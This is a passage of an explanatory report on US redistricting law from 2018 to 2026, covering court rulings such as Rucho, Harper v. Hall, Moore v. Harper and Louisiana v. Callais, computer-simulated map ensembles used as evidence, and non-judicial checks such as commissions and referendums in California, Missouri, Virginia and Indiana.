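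On January 22, 2018, the court gave the legislature and governor until February 15 to pass a new map. They missed the deadline, and the court adopted its own map four days later. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the legislators' appeal, and Pennsylvania voted under the new map that November, according to the League of Women Voters. Each party won nine seats. The map was used again in 2020. The next census required a new one, but the ruling still stands.

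### *Rucho v. Common Cause*

On June 27, 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims. The ruling covered two cases in which trial courts had struck down the maps. Thomas Hofeller had drawn one map for North Carolina Republicans in 2016, with the goal of electing ten Republicans and three Democrats. The other came from Maryland, where Democrats had set out in 2011 to win a seventh of the state's eight seats. They moved roughly 360,000 people out of the 6th district and 350,000 in, although it had only about 10,000 residents too many. Democrats had held the seat ever since.

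Two experts for the North Carolina challengers each generated an ensemble of maps. The first generated 3,000 maps under the legislature's own rules, except partisan advantage, and scored them with the same seven elections Hofeller had used. All of them gave Democrats at least one more seat than the enacted map, and 77 percent gave them three or four more. The second expert used more general rules to generate 24,518 maps. More than 99 percent of these gave Democrats at least one more seat than the enacted map, and more than 70 percent gave them two or three more.

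Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, didn't dispute these figures. He called the two maps "blatant examples of partisanship" and conceded that the results of such gerrymandering "reasonably seem unjust." But he argued that federal judges had no legal standard for deciding when a map goes too far.

The argument starts from the premise that some partisanship is lawful. The Constitution has state legislatures draw congressional districts but lets Congress override them, and the Court had long allowed legislators to consider politics. A judge therefore has to decide how much partisan advantage is too much, which requires some idea of a fair result.

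Roberts described three ideas of fairness and argued that they conflict. A judge could want more competitive districts, but if most districts are close, a narrow statewide lead can give one party nearly every seat. A judge could instead want each party to have safe seats in proportion to its support, but this leaves many voters without a real contest, and the Constitution doesn't require proportional representation. A judge could also use traditional rules such as compactness, but these can favor the party whose voters are better spread out. Roberts considered the choice among these ideas political and saw nothing in the Constitution to guide it.

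He also explained why courts could still hear other redistricting cases. Courts can enforce equal populations with simple arithmetic and order a state to stop sorting voters by race, but they can't order legislators to stop being partisan.

The North Carolina trial court had tried to limit its test to gerrymanders likely to last. Roberts replied that judges are bad at predicting elections, citing the Court's own cases. In 2004 the Court rejected a challenge by Pennsylvania Democrats, who held seven of the state's 19 House seats and won 11 two years later.

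Finally, Roberts rejected the use of an ensemble as the baseline. He reasoned that a state's rules can change from one redraw to the next, and the gerrymanderers may write them, so the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. Even if everyone accepted the baseline, he wrote, a judge would still not know how far from the median a map could lawfully be, whether 20, 40 or 60 percent.

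### Justice Kagan's reply

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the baseline is neutral because it varies from state to state. A judge using it takes the state's geography, voters and rules as given and asks what maps would result if nobody were seeking partisan gain, which doesn't require a personal theory of fairness.

As an example, Kagan compared Maryland with Massachusetts. Republicans win about 35 percent of the statewide vote in both states. In Massachusetts they are spread so evenly that ordinary maps elect only Democrats. In Maryland they are concentrated in two corners of the state, and before 2011 they reliably won two seats. A judge who believed in proportional representation would find a problem in both states, but a judge using Kagan's baseline would find one only in Maryland, because Democrats there had broken up a Republican area that the state's rules would normally have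 kept together.

To decide how much partisan skew is too much, Kagan proposed starting with the map before the Court, which was more skewed than any of 3,000 alternatives. She also noted that judges routinely decide whether a harm is "substantial," for example in antitrust cases. The trial courts had required more than an extreme result. Challengers had to prove that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their party and that the map substantially weakened the other side's votes. The state could then offer a legitimate explanation.

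This is a convincing answer for a map outside the entire ensemble, because any sensible cutoff would exclude it. It is less convincing for a map more partisan than, say, 90 percent of the alternatives. Roberts was also right to worry about mapmakers who write their own criteria, but voters can prevent this by setting the rules themselves, as Utah voters did. Kagan's approach seems strongest in states where voters have set the rules.

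The two opinions also disagreed about how long gerrymanders last. Kagan wrote that mapmakers once worked from guesses, which sometimes led to dummymanders, or gerrymanders that backfired, and that this was "not likely in today's world." Mapmakers now had data on individual voters and could generate thousands of maps, so she expected their gerrymanders to withstand "all but the most titanic shifts in the political tides." She thought machine learning would make gerrymanders even stronger.

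The 2026 elections partly undercut Kagan's argument, because Republican mapmakers had all the advantages she described and still missed most of their targets. The swing may have been titanic, and the Upshot estimates that gerrymanders still saved Republicans many seats. Even so, the results support Roberts's doubts about forecasting how a map will perform.

*Rucho* also undid rulings against maps in two other states. Earlier in 2019, in *League of Women Voters of Michigan et al v. Benson* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had barred Michigan from using the challenged districts again. A federal court in Ohio had also ruled against that state's map.

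Roberts pointed to state constitutions as an alternative and gave the example of Florida, whose supreme court had struck down a congressional map in 2015 under an amendment against partisan favoritism. Kagan asked why state judges could find a workable standard if federal judges couldn't. Pennsylvania's justices had relied on a clause that required elections to be "free and equal" and gave no more specific standard.

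### North Carolina's state courts

State judges in North Carolina soon took up Roberts's suggestion. In September 2019, three trial judges of the Wake County Superior Court ruled in *Common Cause v. Lewis*, striking down the state House and Senate maps that Hofeller had drawn in 2017. They relied mainly on a clause from 1776, "All elections shall be free," and read the state's guarantees of equal protection, speech and assembly in light of it.

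Chen, Pegden and Jonathan Mattingly testified. According to Common Cause, the advocacy group that brought the case, the three used different mathematical methods, but all followed the neutral criteria the legislature had published and all found the maps to be extreme outliers. The judges looked at the statewide result and also compared individual districts with their simulated counterparts. They had Hofeller's files too, and noted that no defense witness had denied that the maps were deliberate and effective gerrymanders. They concluded that Republicans would keep both chambers in "all but the most unusual election scenarios."

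The judges ruled unanimously, although they described themselves as having different political outlooks. They acknowledged that both parties had drawn maps this way for decades, if less precisely, but said that a long history doesn't make a practice constitutional.

The legislature based its replacements on Chen's simulated maps, and the court approved most of its work on October 28, 2019, as the case filings published by Common Cause show. The same judges blocked the congressional map that had survived *Rucho*, and the legislature replaced it before the 2020 election. North Carolina used these new districts only once, because the census required another redraw.

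In 2021 the Republican legislature passed new maps for Congress and both of its own chambers, and voters and advocacy groups sued again. A trial court panel found in January 2022 that legislators had drawn the maps for partisan advantage, but held that the state constitution gave courts no power to intervene. The state supreme court, which had a Democratic majority, reversed in February and struck down the maps.

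The replacement maps also had to pass a computer test. Gregory Herschlag and Mattingly checked proposed congressional and state Senate maps for partisan symmetry, according to Herschlag and colleagues. On February 23 the trial panel accepted the legislature's new plans for the state House and Senate but rejected its congressional plan and adopted one drawn by court-appointed experts. Under that map, North Carolina elected seven Republicans and seven Democrats to Congress in November.

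Voters also gave the state supreme court a Republican majority that month. On December 16, shortly before the new justices took office, the old majority rejected the legislature's replacement Senate map, according to Democracy Docket's *North Carolina Supreme Court GOP Majority Permits Partisan Gerrymandering, Reversing Prior Decisions* (2023). The new majority then agreed to rehear the case. Two justices objected that the court should not overturn a precedent merely because its membership had changed, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Supreme Court of North Carolina 2023 Review and 2024 Preview*.

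The North Carolina Supreme Court reheard the arguments in *Harper v. Hall* (2023) on March 14 and ruled on April 28. By five votes to two, it held that courts can't decide partisan gerrymandering claims under the state constitution. According to PBS's *North Carolina Supreme Court vacates state's congressional, legislative maps* (2023), the court threw out both the 2021 maps and their 2022 replacements, which left the legislature free to draw new ones. In 2024, under the legislature's next congressional map, the state elected ten Republicans and four Democrats to the U.S. House.

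The new majority argued, much as Roberts had, that there was "no judicially manageable standard" for these claims (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). The text of the state constitution had not changed in the 14 months before the April 2023 reversal. The Heritage Foundation's *New NC Supreme Court Majority Overturns Prior Majority’s Unconstitutional Interference in Redistricting* defends the reversal on the ground that the constitution assigns redistricting to the legislature, subject only to explicit limits. Doyle (2026), in a Rutgers law review article, calls the decision an obstacle to self-government and examines the influence of judicial elections.

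### *Moore v. Harper*

While the North Carolina justices were reversing their 2022 ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court was considering whether it had been within their power. The Constitution says that each state's "Legislature" shall set the rules for congressional elections. North Carolina's Republican leaders argued that state courts therefore couldn't use a state constitution to overturn a congressional map. If they had won, challengers could have used the state-court route that Roberts described in *Rucho* only against state legislative maps.

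Although the state court's reversal raised doubts about whether there was still a case to decide, the justices rejected the legislators' argument 6–3 in *Moore v. Harper* on June 27, 2023. They held that state legislatures remain bound by their state constitutions when they make rules for federal elections, and that state courts can enforce those limits.

The majority added that state judges may not go so far beyond ordinary judicial review that they take over the legislature's role, and that federal courts can step in if they do. The justices didn't say where that limit lies or whether North Carolina's 2022 ruling had crossed it. *Moore* didn't help North Carolina's voters, because the state's supreme court had already given up the power that *Moore* protected.

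State law now largely determines whether a challenge can succeed. Simone Leeper of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that litigates redistricting cases, told The New Republic (2026) that each state follows its own standard. The center is suing over Florida's 2026 map under the same anti-gerrymandering amendment that Roberts cited as an example, but Florida used the map in November.

### Ohio, 2022

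An unusually explicit amendment that Ohio voters approved in 2018 forbids any congressional map that passes without bipartisan support and "unduly favors or disfavors a political party." In January 2022 the state supreme court ruled that the legislature's 2021 map broke this rule and also split three counties unduly. Chen and Kosuke Imai, working for the challengers, had compared the map with simulated ones, and the court also considered partisan symmetry and related scores.

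The state's redistricting commission then took over the job of replacing the map. In July the court ruled that the commission's map was also unlawful because it unduly favored Republicans. By then Ohio had already held its primary under that map and efforts to produce another had stalled, so the state used it in the November election.

The Ohio court had issued both rulings by four votes to three, with the Republican chief justice, Maureen O'Connor, joining the three Democrats. O'Connor retired at the end of the year. In June 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the July judgment and told the Ohio court to reconsider it in light of *Moore*. The Ohio court dismissed the case in September, and the state used the map again in 2024.

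Later evidence supports the original rulings. Herschlag and colleagues examined earlier elections whose results the mapmakers could have seen when they drew the lines. They found that in every one, the 2022 map put more Republican voters in its third, fourth and fifth most Democratic districts than 98 percent of their simulated maps did. The 2021 map was just as extreme in all but two of these elections.

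### Why the remedies failed

| Case | Did the court accept the evidence? | Was the map replaced? | Does the remedy still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2018 | Yes | Yes, for 2018 and 2020 | The ruling does; the map expired after the census |
| *Rucho*, 2019 | The majority didn't dispute it | Not by this case; state judges later blocked North Carolina's map | There was none |
| *Common Cause v. Lewis*, 2019 | Yes | Yes, for 2020 | No; the state supreme court rejected its legal basis in 2023 |
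| *Harper v. Hall*, 2022 | Yes | Yes, for 2022 | No; reversed after 14 months |
| Ohio, 2022 | Yes | The 2021 map was, by another that the court rejected | No; voters used the rejected map twice |

None of the five challenges ultimately failed because judges doubted the evidence. Two failed because the courts lacked authority. In *Rucho*, the majority said federal courts had no authority to decide partisan gerrymandering claims, and in Ohio, the judges could reject maps but couldn't get a lawful one in place before the election. The remedy in *Harper* failed because the court's membership changed and the court reversed its earlier ruling. That reversal also removed the legal basis of *Lewis*.

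These categories overlap. The *Harper* majority said its decision was about the court's authority, but the court reached that decision after new justices joined. In Ohio, a justice who had cast a deciding vote left the court before it dismissed the case.

Judges who ruled for legislatures often accepted the challengers' facts, as the Pennsylvania trial judge, the *Rucho* majority and the 2022 North Carolina trial panel did. Simulated maps were evidently good enough to show that a map favored one party. They had much less visible effect on whether judges thought courts could intervene, and the votes on that question followed party lines in Pennsylvania, *Rucho* and both *Harper* rulings. The main exceptions are O'Connor in Ohio and the unanimous trial judges in *Lewis*.

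Five cases are too few to estimate how often ensemble evidence succeeds. Three came from North Carolina, several relied on the same experts, and challengers tend to sue over the worst maps. Most of the challenged maps were far outside their ensembles, so judges rarely had to rule on a borderline one, although Ohio's 2022 map was close to borderline.

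## Race, the Voting Rights Act and the computed baseline

After *Rucho*, federal courts stopped hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering, but voters could still bring claims about race. Many sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. In April 2026 the Supreme Court made these suits much harder to win, partly because the majority thought computers had made it easy for challengers to find a better map.

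### Section 2 and the *Gingles* test

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying or limiting the vote because of race. Black residents made up 35 percent of Mobile, Alabama, but had never elected a candidate of their choice to the city commission. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against residents who had sued, because they hadn't proved that anyone intended this result. Private suits of this kind fell from 60 to 10 in a year.

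Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 to cover results. A practice now breaks the law if minority voters have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to take part in politics and elect the representatives they want. The amendment adds that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court explained how to prove such a claim against a district map. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) lists three conditions that challengers had to meet first:

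1. The minority group is large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
2. Its members mostly support the same candidates.
3. White voters usually vote together in large enough numbers to defeat those candidates.

A judge then considered the wider circumstances, such as a history of discrimination, to decide whether politics was equally open to the group. To meet the first condition, challengers usually submitted an illustrative map with an additional majority-minority district, where a minority group makes up most of the voters.

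Justice Kagan gave a simplified example in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). One of a state's six districts is a round county in the middle, where 90 percent of residents are Black. The other five districts are 90 percent white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and puts one in each new district. If the districts have equal populations and everyone is either Black or white, each new district is about 23 percent Black, and Republicans win all six. Under *Gingles*, challengers in a state with a history of discrimination could win by pointing to the old district.

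A mapmaker who wanted only to defeat Democrats could draw the same six slices as one who wanted to weaken Black voters, so no one can tell the motive from the map alone. Motive didn't matter under *Gingles*, because Section 2 covered effects. It did matter in racial gerrymandering suits, which rest on the Fourteenth Amendment and let voters of any race challenge a district if race was the main reason for its lines. States therefore had to consider race enough to satisfy Section 2 without making it the main reason for a district's lines.

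### From Alabama's benchmark to the missing map

After the 2020 census, Alabama adopted a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of seven. Challengers sued under Section 2 and asked for a second district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. Alabama argued that judges should compare its map with millions of maps drawn by computer without racial data. Under this test, the challengers could win only if the state's map had fewer majority-minority districts than the average or median of the computer-drawn maps.

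Challengers had used similar ensembles against partisan gerrymanders, but here the state wanted to use one in its defense. A program that ignores race does nothing to keep a minority community in one district, so a group that is outnumbered in most places will seldom form a majority in a district. Moon Duchin and Douglas Spencer found that race-blind ensembles contained far too few majority-Black districts, as Marrinan (2026) recounts in *Without the Voting Rights Act, Black Voting Power Will Shrink by Algorithm*. Kenny and colleagues estimated only a small national loss from ignoring race, but they also counted districts where minorities were less than a majority.

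In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Court voted 5–4 to reject Alabama's benchmark. The majority held that Section 2 depends on a map's effects, so a race-blind process was not a complete defense. It also noted an objection that the simulations were complicated and expensive and that only a few university researchers could run them.

A year later, in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Court expected more from challengers' computer analysis. The state, accused of racial gerrymandering, said it had sorted voters by party. The majority faulted the challengers' experts for not controlling for politics, which it thought an algorithm could easily do. It also faulted the challengers for offering no alternative map that achieved the state's partisan goal with greater racial balance. In a Texas case in 2025, the Court held that the lack of such a map should decide,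 or nearly decide, a racial gerrymandering claim in the state's favor.

### *Louisiana v. Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but only one of the six districts on its 2022 map had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2. The challengers' illustrative maps joined Black communities in Baton Rouge and Lafayette to others in the rural northeast. Their preferred version would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

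Legislators protected Letlow and two Republican House leaders by running the new majority-Black district about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport instead. Another group of voters then sued, calling that district a racial gerrymander. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with them, 6–3. The majority held that race had driven the district's design and that Section 2, as the majority now interpreted it, hadn't required the district.

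Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, started from the phrase "less opportunity." A voter's chance of electing a favored candidate depends on who else is in the district, which depends on the state's criteria for drawing it. Alito compared these criteria to the parameters of a mapmaking algorithm. The law fixes some, such as the number of districts and nearly equal populations, and the legislature may add others, such as compactness, protection for incumbents or an advantage for one party. He concluded that a minority voter is entitled only to "whatever opportunity results from the application of the State's combination of permissible criteria."

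The state's own criteria become the baseline. In *Rucho*, Chief Justice Roberts had rejected this kind of baseline, partly because gerrymanderers may write the criteria. He joined Alito's opinion, which also allows the criteria to include partisan advantage.

Alito also relied on the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only deliberate discrimination. He reasoned that Congress may enforce that ban but not enlarge it, so a state should lose only when the evidence strongly suggests that it discriminated on purpose, although challengers don't formally have to prove intent. He gave the example of a state whose algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts but which rejects them all without a legitimate reason.

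The majority kept the outline of the *Gingles* test but changed each part.

| What challengers must show | Under *Gingles* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Another district is possible | An illustrative map with a reasonably drawn majority-minority district | The map must also meet all the state's lawful goals, including political ones, as well as the state's map does, and its makers can't use race as a criterion |
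| Voters divide by race | Minority voters support the same candidates, and white voters usually defeat them | Party loyalty can't explain the division |
| Politics isn't equally open | Past and present discrimination and its lasting effects | Mainly present-day, intentional discrimination in voting |

The U.S. Supreme Court gave four reasons for the change. Black Americans now vote at rates similar to everyone else's. Both parties compete in the states where most Section 2 suits arise. *Rucho* gave challengers a reason to present partisan complaints as racial ones. Finally, experts can now generate thousands or even millions of maps, so challengers could easily find one that met all of a state's goals with greater racial balance, if it existed.

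The majority was responding to a real difficulty. A judge who orders another majority-Black district in Louisiana is in practice also ordering another Democratic one, and in *Rucho* the Court had told federal judges not to move seats between the parties. Kagan replied that Congress knew in 1982 that race and party were increasingly linked, and that it chose a test of effects anyway because states can almost always give a reason other than race for what they do. She also accused the majority of undoing *Milligan*, in which the Court had refused to revise the *Gingles* test only three years earlier.

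### A goal no other map can meet

Alito's claim about computers holds in some cases. Suppose a legislature wants five Republican seats and one Democratic seat, so it puts the Democratic seat in a mostly white city and splits up a Black community elsewhere. Challengers might find a map that also gives Republicans five seats but has a Black majority in the Democratic district. Faster software would help them find it, and the state would have to explain why it had rejected such a map.

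In Kagan's six-district example, if the legislature says it wants six safe Republican seats, any map with a majority-Black district will have at most five, so the challengers lose however many maps their software generates. Tennessee's 2026 map raises the same problem, because restoring a majority-Black, Democratic district in Memphis would prevent Republicans from winning all nine seats.

The difficulty isn't limited to clean sweeps. Suppose a state scores its map M on several goals, with a higher score better for each. Challengers need another map, M′, with greater racial balance and

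score<sub>i</sub>(M′) ≥ score<sub>i</sub>(M) for every goal i

An optimizer can search for a map that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. If the state adopts such a map, M′ has to tie it on every goal. A tie may be possible if the only goal is a number of seats, since many maps can produce the same number. It is much harder if the state also sets exact margins for particular incumbents, which *Callais* allows.

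Better software can therefore help the state more than its challengers. Challengers may fail to match the state's map because a skilled optimizer drew it or because it had to meet a long list of goals, and neither explanation rules out a racial motive.

The ban on using race also makes the challengers' search harder. In Cannon and colleagues' experiments on the Louisiana House, programs designed to create majority-Black districts found far more of them than ordinary runs did. Challengers who can't search for these districts directly may therefore miss possible maps that have more of them. They could perhaps generate maps without racial data and count the majority-Black districts afterward, as Alito's example seems to assume, but Kagan pointed out that the majority hadn't explained what it meant to "use" race. The state, meanwhile, can seek partisan advantage using past votes, which closely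 track race in places like Louisiana.

A state may not need a partisan goal. Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor, argues in Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that protecting incumbents can shut minority voters out indefinitely. If those voters have never elected their preferred candidate, a new district that let them do so would usually unseat an incumbent. Kagan expected states to cite other goals, such as keeping existing districts largely intact.

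### Alabama and later cases

Alabama soon succeeded without claiming a partisan goal. After losing *Milligan*, its legislature had passed another map with one majority-Black district, along with new criteria for drawing districts. After an 11-day trial, a three-judge court ruled in 2025 that legislators had intentionally discriminated. The judges found that the new criteria made it "mathematically impossible" to draw the second district the court had ordered.

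For the 2024 election, Alabama used a court-ordered map that an independent expert had drawn without reference to race. It contained two districts where Black voters could elect their preferred candidates, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Reinstates Racially Discriminatory Map for Alabama’s 2026 Congressional Elections* (2026).

After *Callais*, the Supreme Court set aside the order against the legislature's map. The three judges blocked the map again on May 26, and the justices lifted that block on June 2 in an unsigned order, *Allen v. Milligan* (2026). The majority found that the challengers' map did not do "just as well" on two of the state's goals, keeping the Gulf Coast together and not putting two incumbents in the same district. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the state's criteria never mentioned party, and that neither legislator who led the redraw had testified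 to a partisan purpose.

Lawmakers had rejected a plan that kept the Gulf Coast together and gave Black voters real power in two districts, Britt (2026) reports in *Alabama says it had no choice. The record says it did*. That plan would have answered one of the Court's objections, but it might still have failed on the state's other criteria or because its makers had considered race.

The order also changed how judges treat evidence of intent. In May, Sotomayor had argued in *Allen v. Caster* that *Callais* didn't affect the separate finding that Alabama had deliberately discriminated in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. In June the majority applied the matching-map requirement to that claim too, and said the lower court had wrongly treated the state's legal disagreement with an earlier order as proof of racial hostility. The ruling was preliminary and decided only that Alabama was likely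 to win. If the reasoning stands, challengers could persuade a trial court that legislators discriminated on purpose and still lose because they have no map that meets the state's goals.

The timing also favored the state. In 2022 Alabama told the Court that four months was too little time to change maps before a primary. Sotomayor wrote that in 2026 officials in three counties had at most seven days to reassign about 600,000 voters by hand. Karlan notes that the justices put *Callais* into effect at once, although some Louisiana voters had already mailed in their ballots.

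*Callais* has also unsettled cases about other offices and other minority groups. Black voters in Mississippi had won a Section 2 challenge to the state's supreme court districts, but they lost that victory and the special elections they expected because of *Callais* (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). In August a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider a 2023 ruling against Georgia's congressional and legislative maps (Rice, 2026, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*). In October the Supreme Court sent back two cases from Washington State, where a judge had found that a map discriminated against Latino voters (Hutzler, 2026, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*). The Georgia and Washington orders require new proceedings and don't declare the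 maps lawful.

States that want to keep their majority-minority districts may also have to defend them. The Congressional Research Service warns that opponents might now argue that districts drawn to comply with Section 2 are racial gerrymanders.

Kagan predicted that *Callais* could lead to the largest fall in minority representation since the period after Reconstruction. The 2026 elections were a poor test of this prediction, because a Democratic landslide helped the party hold its redrawn seat in Alabama. An election law expert quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thought the results might have softened the ruling's immediate political effect but not its long-term consequences. Kenny and colleagues' estimates for all-out gerrymandering also suggest that the losses could grow. Karlan expects Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina to consider new maps for the next elections, and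 she expects a much harsher round of redistricting after the 2030 census.

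## Checks outside the courts: commissions, referendums, disclosure and drawing rules

After *Rucho* and *Callais*, opponents of a congressional gerrymander have few ways to win in federal court. They can still try to take mapmaking away from legislators, put a map to a public vote or force its makers to disclose how they drew it. They can also propose drawing rules that reduce how much a party can gain from a cleverly drawn map.

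### Commissions

Nine states have independent redistricting commissions, according to The New Republic. Each of Colorado's commissions has 12 members: four Republicans, four Democrats and four people who belong to neither party. A map needs a supermajority that includes at least two of the unaffiliated members, so the two parties can't approve one on their own. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colorado's commission for state legislative maps hired mathematicians to build ensembles and used the results to defend its maps before the state supreme court.

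Studies mostly find that commissions reduce partisan bias, but they agree less about whether commissions make elections more competitive. *Gerrymandering the States*, a 2021 book, examined the state legislative maps drawn after the 2010 census. Where Republicans drew the maps, states with more residential segregation between Black and white residents had more pro-Republican bias, with a correlation of about 0.65. The relationship almost vanished for maps drawn by courts or citizen commissions, according to Houston Institute's *How Does the Gerrymandering Arms Race End?*, which shares two authors with the book. Republican mapmakers apparently exploited residential geography in a way that commissions didn't. But states don't adopt commissions at random, so other differences between states could explain some of the gap.

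Jamie Carson, Michael Crespin and Ryan Williamson found that between 1972 and 2012, commissions and courts drew more competitive U.S. House districts than legislatures did. John Henderson, Brian Hamel and Aaron Goldzimer later compared enacted maps with simulated ones and found that independent commissions protected incumbents about as much as legislatures did.

A fair map can also become less fair while its lines stay the same. California's commission drew a state Assembly map that slightly favored Democrats in 2012, by 5.6 points on the book's measure of asymmetry. By 2016 the asymmetry had grown to 13.4 points because Republican support had become more concentrated in rural areas.

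Parties have influenced commissions through public hearings. About half the states have some rule or guidance on keeping "communities of interest" together, and mapmakers often ask residents to describe theirs. After the 2010 census, California Democrats organized supporters to testify for boundaries that would help the party. One speaker, who claimed to represent Asian Americans in the San Gabriel Valley, was a lobbyist living in Sacramento.

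McWhorter and colleagues propose a sampler that limits how much any one statement can matter. They borrow the idea from differential privacy, a method for protecting individuals in a database. If t and t′ are two sets of testimony that differ by one statement, then for any group of maps B,

P(the program picks a map in B, given t) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(the program picks a map in B, given t′)

With ε set to 0.1, one false statement can raise the chance of a given outcome by at most about 10.5 percent. The guarantee weakens quickly against an organized campaign, since 50 false statements could multiply the chance by up to e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. In experiments, the method sometimes limited the effect of false statements more than this worst case implies. A smaller ε gives more protection but also reduces the weight the program gives to honest residents' statements.

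### California sets its commission aside

California's voters gave the state's redistricting commission control of state legislative maps in 2008 and congressional maps in 2010. On November 4, 2025, about 64 percent of voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map with one that favored Democrats. The new map lasts until the commission draws another after the 2030 census. Paul Mitchell drew the Proposition 50 map in three weeks. According to Wang, a normal redraw takes up to six months because mapmakers consult local leaders across the state.

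Supporters saw Proposition 50 as a necessary answer to Texas, because a state that draws fair maps while its rivals gerrymander gives up seats in the U.S. House. Omar Noureldin of Common Cause, which supports commissions, told The New Republic that they work "but only if everyone is using them." The measure was also temporary, and California voters decided on it, whereas Texas voters had no say on their state's new map.

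Opponents could reply that a commission is useful only if it still constrains a party that badly wants the seats. Democrats already held 43 of California's 52 seats, and the new map was meant to win them five of the other nine. The map did not help Democrats in Texas or deter other Republican states, since Florida and Tennessee redrew their maps the following spring. It may not have gained Democrats much in the 2026 landslide either.

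The supporters' argument has spread to Maryland, where voters approved an amendment in November 2026. It lets Democrats draw a map that eliminates the state's only Republican district, according to *Maryland voters approve Democratic redistricting measure to counter Trump gerrymanders* (Cohen, 2026). An earlier attempt had failed in the state Senate.

The same day, Coloradans rejected an amendment that would have protected their commission by requiring it and the state supreme court to approve any mid-decade redraw. The amendment received 47 percent of the vote and needed 55 (Stella, 2026, *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions*). The state Democratic Party had said it would "disarm Colorado." The commission's map remains in place for now because the state supreme court had unanimously blocked a Democratic-aligned plan that could have given the party an advantage in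 seven of eight districts.

Commissions seem to restrain politicians within a state, but they don't restrain rivalry between states. Only Congress could impose the same limits on every state at once. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have made partisan maps much harder to draw, but it failed in the Senate, where Democrats couldn't end the filibuster.

### Missouri's referendum

Missourians can suspend a new law by collecting enough signatures to force a statewide vote on it. After Republicans passed a map in 2025 that split up Kansas City, the group People Not Politicians collected more than 300,000 signatures, according to *Supreme Court Passes on New Congressional Map* (Kroesen, 2026).

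Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, a Republican, had to decide whether the petition was valid. He waited until August 4, 2026, the last day the law allowed, and rejected it. Missouri held its congressional primary that day, using the new map. On September 3, the state supreme court ruled unanimously that the petition was valid. It held that the 2025 map "is not the law and has never been the law," because a valid petition keeps a law from taking effect until voters approve it.

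A week of conflicting orders followed. On September 8 Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block the state ruling. Hours later a federal judge ordered Missouri to use the new map, out of concern that voters would otherwise face candidates they had no part in nominating. Hoskins told local officials to obey the federal judge. On September 10 the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the federal judge's order, and the state court found Hoskins, who had already reversed course, in contempt but did not penalize him.

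In its final ruling on September 25, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Hoskins had known the risks of holding the primary under the new map (Rivas 2026, *Supreme Court smacks down Denny Hoskins for creating Missouri's redistricting mess*). Delay still nearly worked, because if the courts had taken a few more weeks, Missouri might have had to use a map that its voters were about to reject.

Missouri usually votes Republican, but 62 percent of its voters rejected the new map on November 3. They also approved an amendment that limits lawmakers' power to override such votes, according to *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander* (Nichanian, 2026). Republicans could try again, but they would probably face another referendum. The organizers had to run a signature drive and go through a year of lawsuits, and the state's judges faced threats of retaliation. Paul Wilson, the only justice on the ballot, kept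 his seat with 63 percent of the vote. The process also burdened voters, who had chosen nominees in one set of districts and then voted in another.

### Virginia's overturned vote

Virginia's Democrats used a referendum to remove a check on redistricting. The state supreme court had drawn the congressional map in 2021, and Democrats needed a constitutional amendment to replace it mid-decade. The legislature must pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between, before sending it to voters.

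Virginia legislators first passed the redistricting amendment on October 31, 2025, days before that year's election. More than 1.3 million people had already voted early, according to PC Patriot's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting amendment vote*. Legislators passed the amendment again in 2026, and voters approved it on April 21 by 51.7 to 48.3 percent.

The state supreme court voided the result on May 8 in a 4 to 3 decision. It held that the election had already begun when legislators first voted, so no general election had come between the legislature's two votes. The dissenting justices argued that the majority had stretched the word "election" to include early voting, contrary to both Virginia and federal law (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). The court had let the referendum go ahead in February while the appeal was pending, so Virginians campaigned and voted before learning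 that the result wouldn't count. Democrats lost a map that might have given them four more seats.

The waiting period protected voters from a rushed change without requiring anyone to judge whether the map was fair, so it would have stopped a reform just as easily.

### Indiana's refusal

Indiana Republicans could have passed a new map on their own. The proposed map would have given them an advantage in all nine congressional districts by breaking up the two that Democrats held. On December 11, 2025, the state Senate rejected it 31–19, with 21 of the 40 Republican senators voting no. President Trump had pressed these senators for months, and *Indiana GOP rejects Trump’s map in major blow to his gerrymandering push* (Wren, 2025) reports that they ignored threats on their lives.

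The refusal lasted through the 2026 election, but several of the senators who voted no will not be there for the next attempt. Trump endorsed challengers to seven of them, and at least five of the seven lost their primaries on May 5. Two groups allied with Trump and Senator Jim Banks spent more than $8 million on advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Revenge Tour Ousts Rebels Who Defied Redistricting Agenda* (2026). Replacing five "no" votes with "yes" votes would bring support to 24 of the Senate's 50 seats, two short of a majority.

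Indiana Republican legislators had reasons of conscience to refuse the map, and also of self-interest, because its thinner margins might have cost their party seats in a bad year. A program can't get a map enacted if legislators won't vote for it. But party leaders can replace those legislators, and in Indiana they did so in less than five months.

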